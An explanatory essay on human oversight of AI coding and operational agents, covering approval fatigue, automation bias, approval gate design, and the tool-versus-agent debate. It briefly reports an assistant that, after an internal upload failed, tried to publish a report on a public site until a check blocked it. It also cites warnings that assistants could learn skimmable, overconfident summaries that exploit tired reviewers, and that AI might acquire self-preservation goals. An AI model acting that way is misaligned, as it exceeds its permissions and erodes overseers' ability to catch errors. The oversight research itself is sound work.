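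People who check an assistant's work carefully may not check its actions as closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use AI coding agents. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 percent also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the other developers, 67 percent said the same, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The survey covered seven types of action, including reading passwords and other secrets, changing live systems and running destructive commands.

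Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70 percent said they often approved actions without close review, compared with 43 percent of the rest. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more requests. The figures are self-reported, and it can be sensible to approve a harmless request quickly, but developers who worked on safety-critical systems also reported approving most types of action without close review more often than others did.

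### Doctors and wrong advice

Researchers can test reviewers more easily in medicine, where they can often compare a doctor's answer with a known diagnosis. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, recounts how researchers first described automation bias in aviation and later documented it in medical software.

Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but twelve of the next forty were wrong.

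| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with correct advice | Correct ratings with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a good deal, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these cases wrong. Part of the gap may reflect the benefit of correct advice as well as the harm of wrong advice. The advice in the experiment was also wrong much more often than advice from systems in clinical use, and no patient depended on the answers. Radiologists might not do better if errors were rarer, because they would have more reason to trust the system.

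An AI system can also mislead a reviewer by failing to flag something. In an eye-tracking study, ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71 percent without the prompts and 39 percent with them. The study was small and included an unusually high number of errors. But it suggests that the engineer reviewing a deletion list may look at the files the assistant has marked as doubtful and pay less attention to the others.

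Training does not reliably stop reviewers from being misled by an assistant's mistakes. In a randomised trial, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. About 70 percent did, according to NEJM Clinician. The researchers had inserted serious errors into the advice on three of the cases for half of the doctors, and these doctors reasoned less accurately than the others. Because every doctor had taken the course, the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

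Some of this may have little to do with machines. Sánchez cites another experiment in which the same wrong advice hurt doctors' accuracy about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from a machine. Replacing the assistant with a colleague therefore might not make a reviewer much more sceptical.

Even an attentive reviewer may miss a fault that shows up only across many cases. Hundreds of US hospitals used a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. A later study of 38,455 hospital stays found that the model missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88 percent of its alerts were false. Doctors saw the alerts one patient at a time, which made the model's poor overall performance very hard to notice.

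### When does a person improve the result?

The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis that combines the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measures differences with Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. If the standard deviation is 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 means a difference of 5 points.

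People with AI did better than people without it (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

One of the studies tested people on two tasks with an AI that was 73 percent accurate on both. People identified fake hotel reviews with 55 percent accuracy on their own and 69 percent with the AI's help, which was still worse than the AI alone. They identified birds with 81 percent accuracy on their own and 90 percent with help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI, though they didn't test this.

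In more than 95 percent of the systems analysed, a person made the final decision and could therefore overrule the AI even when the AI was right. By contrast, when either the check or the engineer can block a command, the engineer can't lower the detection rate, but she can still reject good commands and slow the work down.

People may be able to learn to do better than the experiments in the meta-analysis suggest. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reexamined its 74 papers and found that only ten included conditions with feedback, in which participants learned the right answers. A typical study had one session of about 30 tasks, with no practice. With feedback, people and AI together did slightly better than whichever of them did better alone (*g* = 0.12), and without feedback slightly worse (*g*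 = −0.17), although neither result is clearly different from zero.

Feedback seemed to matter most when the AI explained its answers. The average *g* was 0.3 for explanations with feedback and −0.31 for explanations without it. An explanation can make wrong advice more convincing, so people may need to see how often the explained answers are right. But none of the studies varied feedback alone, so Berger and colleagues can't show that it caused the difference. Feedback is also hard to arrange in much everyday work. An engineer who approves a deletion in November may not learn it was a mistake until the accountants ask for the file in April.

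The best results in medicine come from tasks where advice is easy to check. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI support. Radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard method, in which two radiologists read each scan. AI support also reduced the reading workload by 44 percent. The trial didn't test the AI alone, so it shows only that radiologists with AI did better than radiologists without it, which is the easier of Vaccaro and colleagues' two comparisons.

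Advice on a whole diagnosis was less useful in a trial by Goh and colleagues, who gave 50 doctors complex written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored a median of 76 percent and those without it 74 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. Sánchez suggests that doctors benefit less from this kind of advice because checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one, whereas a radiologist can check a marked spot on an image by looking at it. This explanation is plausible but untested. The trial had only six cases, and GPT-4 is now an old model. A newer model might give better advice, but doctors would find it no easier to check.

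Cardiologists did better in a trial reported in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*. General cardiologists found clinically significant hallucinations, statements with no basis in the patient's records, in 6.5 percent of responses from a medical model called AMIE. They often described these hallucinations as mild, such as assuming a patient's sex. The paper concludes that cardiologists overseeing the model usually identified its hallucinations, and that the combination made fewer errors overall. The 6.5 percent comes from the cardiologists' own reports, so it would leave out any errors they missed.

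People have caught serious problems outside medicine too. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes how a human reviewer refused malicious code that an AI agent was trying to add to a public software project, though it says that the margin was narrow in several cases. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected diffs, which list exactly what has changed in a program, were less likely to approve destructive commands and three other risky types of action without close review. This may be because careful people inspect diffs, or because a diff gives them something definite to check.

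### Losing the skill to check

A reviewer who can catch mistakes today may become worse at it. In a 1983 paper, Bainbridge called this one of the ironies of automation. As a machine takes over more of the work, its operator gets less practice and knows less about what is happening, but the rare and difficult cases left to the operator need the most skill. Improving the machine can make this worse, because the operator gets even less practice when it fails less often.

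The evidence on whether AI has this effect is mixed. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors in Poland who perform colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel with a camera. In the three months before their clinics introduced AI that marks possible growths, the doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancer, in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found adenomas in 22.4 percent of the colonoscopies they performed without the AI. A change in the mix of patients could explain some of the fall.

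A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. It measured how often they found at least one polyp, or growth, of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
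| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors did better while they had the AI. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found that neither group's rate differed significantly before and after the period with AI. Some individual doctors' rates rose and others fell. Three of the inexperienced doctors performed fewer than 30 colonoscopies each in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest change in that group.

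Pedersen and colleagues point out a difference in timing that may reconcile the two studies. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their unassisted performance, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The Polish doctors may have got used to waiting for the AI's marks, a habit that could fade once the AI is gone. A reviewer who uses an assistant every day, and is supposed to notice when it fails, might not lose that habit.

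Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's irony to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that a reviewer must stay attentive, know the task and understand what the agent is doing. Reading a long stream of plans and commands wears down her attention, and she loses her knowledge of the task as she leaves the work to the agent. As she understands less, she relies more on shortcuts, such as assuming that a fluent explanation is correct or that a plan accurately describes what the agent will do.

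Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop when approvals serve as training data. If tired reviewers approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, training could favour such summaries even when they leave out important problems, which would make mistakes harder for the next reviewer to catch. A developer could cause this unintentionally by treating approval as evidence that the work was good. They present the loop as a potential risk rather than something they have observed, and propose countermeasures such as breaks and planted test errors.

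They consider the objection that the effects are modest and that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks her to authorise actions as part of a plan already under way. They also say that agents are improving too quickly for people to adjust. Rapid improvement could instead reduce the problem, since a more reliable agent makes fewer mistakes for a reviewer to miss. But the remaining mistakes may be harder to find, as the 116 dangerous commands that Anthropic's check missed seem to have been.

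The Norwegian trial gives this objection some support, because the doctors seem to have kept their skills after a period of using AI. But they still performed every colonoscopy themselves, and the AI only marked the screen. If an engineer's assistant finds the old backups, works out which ones matter and writes the deletion command, she may go months without doing any of those things herself, so she could lose more skill than the doctors did.

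## When should an assistant ask, and what should it show?

The testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. A company could respond by asking reviewers more often or less often. The better choice depends on how much a question burdens the reviewer and how much harm the answer is likely to prevent. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz worked out a way to compare the two for LookOut, a Microsoft research project that read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to arrange a meeting. LookOut could then open the calendar and fill in an appointment, ask first, or do nothing.

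### The decision rule

Horvitz compares the expected values (averages weighted by probability) of acting and doing nothing. Let *p* be the probability that the user wants an action, *B* the benefit of acting if the user wants it, and *H* the harm if the user doesn't, both measured against doing nothing. (Horvitz gives each of the four possible outcomes its own value between 0 and 1, but only the differences between them matter.) The expected value of acting is *pB* − (1 − *p*)*H*, and that of doing nothing is zero, so acting is better when *p* is greater than *H* / (*H* + *B*).

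In the full-disk example, suppose (the figures are invented) that deleting the forty old backups would save $20,000 in overnight orders, but would leave the company $50,000 worse off if one of them was the only copy of something it needed. The threshold is then 50,000 / 70,000, or about 71 percent. If the company could save the same orders by renting a larger disk for $38, deleting the backups would save only $38, and the threshold would rise to 99.92 percent.

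The threshold also depends on what the user is doing. Horvitz points out that an unwanted window does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold. Failing to help does more harm when the user is in a hurry, which lowers it.

Asking is usually better than taking an unwanted action and worse than immediately taking a wanted one. Suppose a question costs $60, counting the engineer's time and lost sleep, and she always answers correctly. If *p* is the probability that she wants the action and *B* is its benefit if she does, the expected value of asking is *pB* − 60. When *B* is $20,000, asking is better than doing nothing if *p* is above 0.3 percent and better than acting if *p* is below 99.88 percent, so the assistant should ask whenever *p* is between the two.

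Horvitz's model has no separate term for a user who approves an action that she would have refused if she had understood it. Adding one gives a working rule for choosing between asking and simply acting:

**Ask when (chance the action is wrong) × (loss) × (chance the reviewer notices) exceeds the cost of asking.**

Suppose the assistant has a 2 percent chance of being wrong about the backups. If it deletes them without asking, the expected loss is 2 percent of $50,000, or $1,000. If the engineer notices 17 percent of mistakes, as Anthropic's testers did early in a session, asking her first reduces the expected loss by $170. If she notices 5 percent, as testers did after 50 or more prompts, asking reduces it by only $50. At a cost of $60, asking is worthwhile early in her shift but not after 50 prompts.

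Needless questions therefore reduce the value of important ones. If 50 trivial prompts caused all of that decline, which is uncertain, they reduced the value of this question by $120, or $2.40 each, on top of the time she spent answering them. An assistant that considers each question separately will tend to ask too many, because it ignores the effect on later answers.

An inattentive reviewer doesn't make it safe to act without asking. The rule compares asking only with acting, and sometimes doing neither is better. Here, acting without asking has an expected loss of $1,000, and asking first prevents only $170 of it. If a $38 disk would save the orders, the assistant should leave the files alone and recommend the disk.

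The chance of error is the hardest figure to estimate. An assistant that mistakes orders-0304 for a duplicate will probably be confident about deleting it, so its record on similar jobs gives the company a better estimate than its stated confidence. A rough estimate is often enough, though. If an action has a 0.1 percent chance of causing a $500 loss and the reviewer notices 17 percent of mistakes, asking is worth about eight cents. That pays for about three seconds of an engineer's time at $90 an hour.

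### Four kinds of approval gate

A designer can have the assistant ask less often, help the reviewer notice more, or make mistakes less harmful. The main kinds of approval gate do these things in different ways.

| What the person reviews | With the full disk | Useful for | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each action | The engineer approves each deletion | Rare steps that nobody can undo | Many prompts wear down attention |
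| A plan | Before work starts, she approves "find backups that have a second copy, then delete them" | Catching a wrong approach early | The work may depart from the plan |
| Warning signs | The assistant works alone but asks about a file that changed recently | Long jobs made up mostly of safe steps | Nobody reviews a mistake that gives no warning |
| Finished, reversible work | The assistant moves the files to another disk, and she checks the list in the morning | Work that people have time to undo | The review may come too late |

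To decide which actions need individual approval, a company can rank them by how hard they are to reverse. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a draft framework for documenting what a bank's AI agents may do, proposes twelve classes of action. Drafting a memo is fully reversible, notifying a customer is hard to reverse, and moving money is irreversible. Changing access permissions is worse still, because it can also increase what the agent can do next. On this ranking alone, an agent that reads files without supervision is less risky than one that prepares a bank transfer for one-click approval, although that could change if the files are sensitive.

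Approving a plan replaces dozens of decisions with one, but it is only a useful check if the person reads the plan. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 12 people reviewed an AI system's plan for a piece of writing along with the resulting draft. Four read the plan first, five concentrated on the draft, and three used the plan mainly for reference. A plan can also be too general to reveal a mistake, as with "Delete old backups", which sounds sensible whether or not the list includes orders-0304.

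Claude Code's auto mode asks the user when there are warning signs. When its automated check blocks an action, the assistant usually finds a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode returns to manual approval. In one case at Anthropic, the assistant failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The check blocked the attempt and prompted the user to decide what to do next. That was a good time to ask because the destination had changed from private to public.

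A person who takes over partway through a job also needs time to understand what has already happened. Hsu and colleagues consider this handover the main risk in systems that ask for help only when they are uncertain. They argue that a well-designed agent that works without approvals and stops safely may be less dangerous than one that relies on an inattentive person.

Reviewing finished work makes sense when a mistake is cheap to correct. Suppose moving the backups to another disk reduces the loss from a mistake to $500, the cost of finding and restoring a file. If the chance of error is 2 percent and the engineer has a 17 percent chance of noticing it, asking first is worth only $1.70, so the assistant should move the files and report the move. But the company must keep the files until somebody would notice a mistake, which may not be until April for orders-0304.

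These designs work well together. The assistant could move the files without asking, then ask for approval months later before deleting them permanently. It could also do only the part it is sure about. When LookOut could not work out the exact time of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to the user. Horvitz recommends "doing less" but doing it correctly, because undoing a wrong guess can take longer than finishing a partial job.

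Another option is a sandbox, an isolated environment where an agent's mistakes can't reach anything important. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but "high-maintenance", since someone has to configure each new capability. A sandbox suits testing code better than clearing a disk, because the purpose of clearing a disk is to change the real server.

An assistant should sometimes ask for information instead of permission. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, define a human checkpoint as a pause to obtain permission, clarification or other input. Before an assistant deletes files for an engineer, asking "Does anyone still need the March orders?" may prevent a mistake that asking "Delete 40 files?" would not, because the first question draws on something the engineer knows and the assistant doesn't.

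### What an approval request should show

A longer explanation doesn't necessarily help a reviewer catch mistakes. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. An approval request should therefore make checking easy. For the full disk, it might contain the following:

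| Content | Example | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Exact action | Permanently delete 40 files, with the full command | The command that will run |
| Target | The backup folder on the order server, with every file name | The command that will run |
| Consequences | Frees a third of the disk | A measurement of the disk |
| Way back | None | The storage system |
| Independent evidence | 39 files have an identical copy in the archive; orders-0304 has none | A comparison of the files by ordinary software |
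| Alternatives | Delete only the 39, or rent a larger disk for $38 a month | The assistant |
| If nobody answers | The request expires at 3 a.m. and nothing runs | The approval software |

The independent evidence matters most here. If the assistant has wrongly identified all forty files as duplicates, its summary will repeat the mistake, however clearly it writes. A program that compares the files doesn't rely on the assistant's judgment. It also means the engineer only has to decide about orders-0304 instead of judging forty names.

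Cloudscape's *User authorized actions* (2025), a guide from AWS's library of interface designs, has a similar example. An assistant proposes deleting three databases because nothing has connected to them for 30 days. In its request, the assistant warns that other services still refer to two of them, that deleting them will also delete their automatic backups, and that nobody can undo the deletion. A user told only that the three databases were unused would have had little reason to refuse.

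The guide also advises against preselecting the "approve" button for a risky action, because someone could press Enter by accident. If a request expires, the assistant should report that nothing ran. For a tool the assistant uses repeatedly, the user can grant permission once, for the current conversation or for all future ones. This saves many prompts, but "always allow" is a much bigger decision than approving the single action that prompted it, and both choices appear in the same small menu.

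Horvitz found that people reading longer messages wanted more time before being offered help, so LookOut waited longer before interrupting them. It also withdrew a question if the user didn't respond. An operational assistant could similarly hold less urgent questions until the engineer finishes what she is doing.

### Making people think before they approve

Designers sometimes slow an approval down on purpose. Cloudscape recommends more friction for more serious actions. For an irreversible action on a single item, the user has to type a confirmation phrase before the "allow" button works. Typing the name of a database makes it harder to delete the wrong one by accident, but it doesn't help a user who wrongly thinks nobody needs that database.

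A *cognitive forcing function* goes further by interrupting people's automatic acceptance of a machine's advice, for example by making them form a view first. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) reports an experiment in which online participants looked at photographs of meals and chose an ingredient to replace in order to reduce carbohydrates. A simulated AI system picked the right ingredient 75 percent of the time. Some participants saw its advice and explanation immediately. Others had to decide before seeing the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to request it. The results below cover the questions the AI got wrong.

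| | Advice shown immediately | Forcing function | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the wrong advice | 64% | 48% | – |
| Chose the right ingredient | 8% | 27% | 49% |

When the AI was wrong, the forcing functions helped considerably, but participants still did much worse than people who had no AI advice. Across all questions, people with AI advice chose the right ingredient about equally often with and without forcing (57 and 56 percent), and more often than people without AI (42 percent). The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than a simple delay.

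Later results are less encouraging. In an experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, 214 people reviewed AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. One group answered questions about the assumptions behind the plan, another considered what would happen if an important step changed, a third did both, and a control group did neither. People who examined assumptions accepted faulty work least often, and those who considered changes accepted it most often. These two groups differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from the control group.

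Ghosh and colleagues write in their abstract that the questions about assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance". This overstates the result, because the comparison with no questions was inconclusive. After adjusting for differences between participants and tasks, they found that people who answered these questions had less than half the control group's odds of giving accurate feedback. The two analyses point in opposite directions, so the experiment is weak evidence for adding such questions to an approval screen.

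*AI Watchdog* also cites a study in which 373 people assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias caused by AI recommendations, particularly among participants less inclined to enjoy demanding thinking. A design that works for choosing ingredients may fail in another job, so a company should test it on its own reviewers.

Friction also makes each question take longer. If a forced pause doubled the engineer's chance of noticing a mistake from 17 to 34 percent, it would add $170 to the value of asking about the permanent deletion, which would justify several minutes of her time. For the reversible move, it would add only $1.70, which would justify about one minute. Making her decide which files to keep before she sees the assistant's list might be worthwhile for a few serious deletions, but doing so for every clean-up would leave her with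 much of the work the assistant was supposed to save her.

### Measuring whether a gate works

A company needs some way to find out how often its reviewers notice mistakes. Hsu and colleagues suggest four measures:

- **Time taken.** If an engineer approves a list of forty files as quickly as a single file, she probably isn't reading the list.
- **Edits.** Removing one file before approving the rest is good evidence that she read it.
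- **Rejections.** This rate means little without the other measures.
- **Planted errors.** The company occasionally inserts a harmless mistaken proposal, blocks it from running, and records whether the reviewer catches it.

A company gets the most direct answer by planting errors, because it then knows which proposals are wrong. Anthropic did this with its swapped prompts. The planted errors need to resemble the mistakes the company fears, such as deleting a file that has no backup.

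One reviewer produces too little data for the company to judge her quickly. If it plants 20 errors and she catches two, she could be someone who normally catches 17 percent of mistakes or someone who catches 5 percent, since the chance of that result is about 19 percent in either case. The company would have to combine results from several reviewers or collect them over a long period. It can't simply plant many more errors, because each one is another prompt that takes up her attention.

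Hsu and colleagues would classify a bank's agent as more autonomous if the approval log shows that people accept its proposals by reflex, even if its settings require a person to approve every important action. This is sensible because it prevents the bank from counting an ineffective reviewer as a safeguard.

Mitchell and colleagues propose similar measurements and also suggest tracking whether reviewers request more information as the stakes rise. They warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could reuse the data to judge employees' performance. Reviewers may then work to improve their figures. If the company rewards long review times, for example, an engineer can leave a request open while she does something else. Planted errors are harder to game, but a reviewer who is punished for missing them may start rejecting good proposals to be safe.

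### Remedies beyond the approval screen

Mitchell and colleagues' position paper proposes many other ways to support reviewers but does not test them. The evidence for each comes from other work, and little of it concerns people who approve an AI agent's actions.

| Remedy | With the full disk | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Form a view first, or answer questions | The engineer says which files must stay before seeing the list | Helped with meals; inconclusive for writing plans; failed for psychiatric risk |
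| Automatic checks | Software confirms that each file has a copy | Anthropic's check caught far more dangerous commands than its testers did |
| Review in batches | She sees the whole clean-up as one list of changes | Suggestive survey results from developers, but no trial |
| Planted errors that trigger a break or retraining | She rests after missing one | Anthropic used planted errors to measure review, not to improve it |
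| Breaks, shifts and rotation | A colleague takes over approvals after two hours | Older research on fatigue and monitoring machines |
| Practice without the assistant | She clears a disk by hand once a month | The studies of doctors' skills did not test it |
| Separate roles and better incentives | Someone with no stake in a quick fix approves the deletion | Mitchell and colleagues report no trial |

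One new proposal is to track whether an assistant's summaries become more confident or easier to skim as its reviewers tire. This is meant to detect an assistant that is adapting to weak review.

Automatic checks have the strongest support, and they leave people fewer questions to answer. Breaks and rotation have the practical advantage that they don't depend on reviewers noticing their own tiredness.

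Incentives may matter more than the lack of trials on them suggests. An engineer who wants to go back to bed benefits from approving the deletion at once, and so does a manager whose bonus depends on how quickly the team closes incidents. A second engineer with neither incentive would find it easier to refuse. But the company would have to pay someone to be awake and free to read the list, which at a small company could cost more than the mistakes the second engineer prevented.

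## Why are assistants being allowed to act without asking?

A company that can't afford a second reviewer at night may let its assistant act without asking. The makers of some leading coding assistants have now made this the usual arrangement, with software rather than the user checking actions. More than a decade earlier, writers on AI safety were arguing about whether people would let AI systems act by themselves, and whether people needed to.

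### Tools and agents

The best-known argument for AI that only gives information is in Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). The institute wanted to work out how to give a very powerful AI safe goals. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought the institute had neglected a simpler option, which he called "tool" AI.

His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one and lets the driver decide whether to follow it. A tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would best achieve some result. The tool then shows people the calculation, including the alternatives and their likely effects, while the agent carries out the action. In most software, programmers can separate the calculation from the action and leave out the action.

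Karnofsky argued that this design would be much safer, even for AI far more capable than people. A program that only calculates and displays results isn't pursuing a goal, so it has no reason to mislead its user. People could examine its reasoning and even use the program to work out how to build a safe agent. He expected advanced AI to take this form by default, because nearly all software already did.

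An assistant that lists forty old backups and recommends deleting them is a tool in this sense. But if programmers can easily leave out the step that runs the delete command, they can easily add it later. A system administrator who commented on Karnofsky's post described doing this routinely. He would write a program to answer a question, and once it did so reliably, he would let it act with as little human input as possible.

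Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that tools will lose to agents in general. (The "want" in the title stands for pressure from the people who choose between them.) Part of the argument is economic. When one step of a process gets faster, the slower steps take up more of the total time. If a person accounts for half the time a decision takes, even an infinitely fast machine can only double the speed. Suppose an assistant takes ten minutes to investigate a full disk and an engineer takes ten minutes to check its proposal. Removing her review would save half the time. If a newer assistant investigates in one minute, the job takes eleven minutes, and removing her review would save ten of them. As the assistant gets faster, her review takes up a larger share of the time and seems harder to justify.

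The person may also stop adding anything. Branwen cites "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of a computer. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to check for blunders. Later, players mainly chose among moves the computer suggested. From about 2007, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

The other part of the argument is that agents will be more intelligent. A system that can choose which data to collect, which experiment to run and how long to think about a problem will learn more than one that only receives data. An agent can also do anything a tool can by choosing not to act, so in principle it should never do worse than a tool.

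That last step assumes the agent has already learned when not to act, which a company with irreplaceable backups can't take for granted. Many actions that help a system learn are harmless, so an assistant can run its own searches and measurements while a person still controls deletion. The economic argument is harder to answer, but it is a prediction of what people will choose, not of whether they will be safe. Branwen accepts that laws, fear of rare disasters and the risk of many systems failing together could slow the change, but expects the pressure to continue.

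### A scientist that doesn't act

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) developed the idea of a non-acting AI much further. They say a system's agency depends on its intelligence, the range of actions open to it and how strongly it pursues goals. They think current training methods can give a system goals that nobody intended, including self-preservation. As an alternative, they propose "Scientist AI", which would be trained to explain what it observes instead of imitating or pleasing people. One part would generate theories about the world, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities. To keep it from influencing events through its forecasts, people could ask for predictions about an imagined world in which those forecasts have no effect.

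Such a system could act as a guardrail for agents. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes installing a software patch. The predictor would estimate the likely consequences, and other software would allow the patch only if the risks were below set limits. In the full-disk example, the predictor might estimate a 2 percent chance that the deletion would destroy the only copy of some data. If the company's limit was 0.1 percent, the software would block the deletion.

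*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, an essay on an online forum, objects that observation alone can't show what causes what. If servers with old backups also fail more often, the backups may cause the failures, or both may result from poor maintenance. Deleting some backups would help to settle it. The essay therefore predicts that AI that can't experiment will fall behind AI that can. This is a real limit, but people could run experiments that the predictor designs, as Bengio and colleagues propose. The system would learn more slowly but might still learn as much.

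The essay also points out that a plan can be dangerous even if the system that wrote it never carries it out. A system asked how to cure cancer, for example, might recommend building an agent to do it. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that someone could turn their predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next, doing it and reporting the result. They say preventing this would take security measures and laws as well as technical safeguards.

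The most practical objection is that customers want agents. In an interview with Wiblin in April 2026, Bengio agreed that the world was demanding them and said he was extending the design to provide them. An honest predictor can estimate the probability that an action will achieve a user's goal and meet a safety goal. Software could compare these estimates and choose an action. Bengio thinks he can give such an agent the same kind of safety guarantees as the predictor.

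*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (July 2026) sets out a formal argument that covers only the predictor. Its guarantees concern goals that might arise inside the predictor, and they don't stop anyone from using it as part of an agent. Bengio's organisation, LawZero, had only about $35 million at the time of the interview, while a full-scale model would cost billions. Critics fear the model will arrive too late to matter.

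Karnofsky wanted a person to consider each action an AI proposed, while Bengio's guardrail gives that job to a machine. 80,000 Hours, which published the interview, describes the guardrail as an independent filter between the agent and the world. Companies have since put similar filters into everyday products, but built them from ordinary language models.

### What users do as they gain experience

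If Branwen is right, people will give assistants more freedom as they get used to them, even when nobody makes them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found this pattern in Claude Code. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent.

Experienced users also interrupted the assistant more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for newer users. A turn is the work that follows one instruction. Anthropic concludes that as people gain experience, they move from approving each action to monitoring the work and intervening when necessary, rather than giving up oversight.

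The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical, saying that experienced users don't intervene much more often and still let about 91 percent of turns run without interruption. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32 percent, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17 percent of interruptions came because the assistant was slow, stuck or doing too much. None of the five reasons Anthropic lists is specifically to stop a dangerous action. Some corrections may have prevented harm, but the interruption rate mostly measures how often users steer the assistant.

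The survey by Wu and colleagues gives another reason to doubt that people replaced approval with monitoring. If they had, those who gave agents more autonomy should use other safeguards more. They tested 110 combinations of an activity and a safeguard, and found no significant link between autonomy and safeguard use in any of them. Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve actions with less scrutiny when an agent did ask. While 57 percent of developers said they watched an agent's output and intervened when needed, only 20 percent logged or audited its actions.

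The autonomy people grant an assistant seems to depend more on the person than on the task. In the same survey, differences between developers explained 27.6 percent of the variation in reported autonomy, while differences between activities explained only 2.1 percent. On average, developers gave agents more freedom in testing than in planning or security work, but they disagreed widely about each activity.

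Anthropic also measured how long Claude Code worked before stopping. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. This growth was steady and didn't jump with each new model, so better models can't be the whole explanation. Users may also have come to trust the assistant more or given it harder work.

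In a separate sample of about a million tool calls by Anthropic's business customers, a person seemed to be involved in 87 percent of calls for the simplest tasks but only 67 percent for complex ones. Approving every step becomes less practical when there are more steps, so the tasks that are hardest to understand may get the least supervision.

These figures come from one developer's customers, and a model classified the tool calls. New users of Claude Code also started with manual approval, so some of the change may be people finding the setting they prefer. Users who stay for 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start. Even so, a doubling is large, and later figures are consistent with the same trend.

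According to Anthropic, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some commands to run without approval by June 2026. About 5 percent of these rules allowed any command, and another 43 percent covered programs such as Python, which can do almost anything a command can. Sixty-two percent of users had bypassed permissions or told the assistant not to ask again about commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

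### The change of default

In August 2026, Anthropic replaced manual approval with auto mode, its automated check on tool calls, as the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In October, it announced that it would make auto mode the default in most of its other Claude apps too. Large organisations got more time to review the change, and users can still switch back.

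Anthropic mainly argued that the automated check caught far more dangerous commands than the testers in its experiment did. The June figures support a different argument, which may be stronger. Many users had already removed the approval step, so without an automated check, their assistants' commands would probably have run unchecked.

The company had commercial reasons as well. It reports that business customers who adopted auto mode completed about 25 percent more pull requests (sets of proposed changes to a program). Those customers chose to adopt it, so they may have differed from other customers, and more changes don't necessarily mean better software. Still, Branwen predicted that this advantage would lead people to choose agents.

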